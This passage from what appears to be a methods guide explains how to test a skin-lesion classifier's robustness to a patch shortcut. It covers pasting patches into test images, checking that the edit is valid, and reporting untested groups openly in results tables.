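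2. If nobody can find such images, make them by editing. Le and colleagues pasted patches into 479 malignant test images, which is enough for a margin of about 4 points. Somebody has to check that the edit leaves the lesion intact, and the pasted patches should differ from any used in training. Testing each lesion with and without its patch gives the smaller, paired margin. The edit itself also needs a test. Pasting patches beside benign lesions and comparing the scores with those of benign lesions that have real patches shows whether the network responds to both in the same way. If it doesn't, the result for the malignant lesions measures the response to pasted patches only.

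3. If editing isn't possible either, report that robustness to the shortcut is unmeasured. The results table should keep a row for the missing group, with a count of zero and no accuracy, and give the number of test images and the margin for every other group. Any worst-group accuracy should name the groups it covers. A reader can then see that "78% on the worst of three groups" leaves open how the classifier handles a malignant lesion with a patch beside it.
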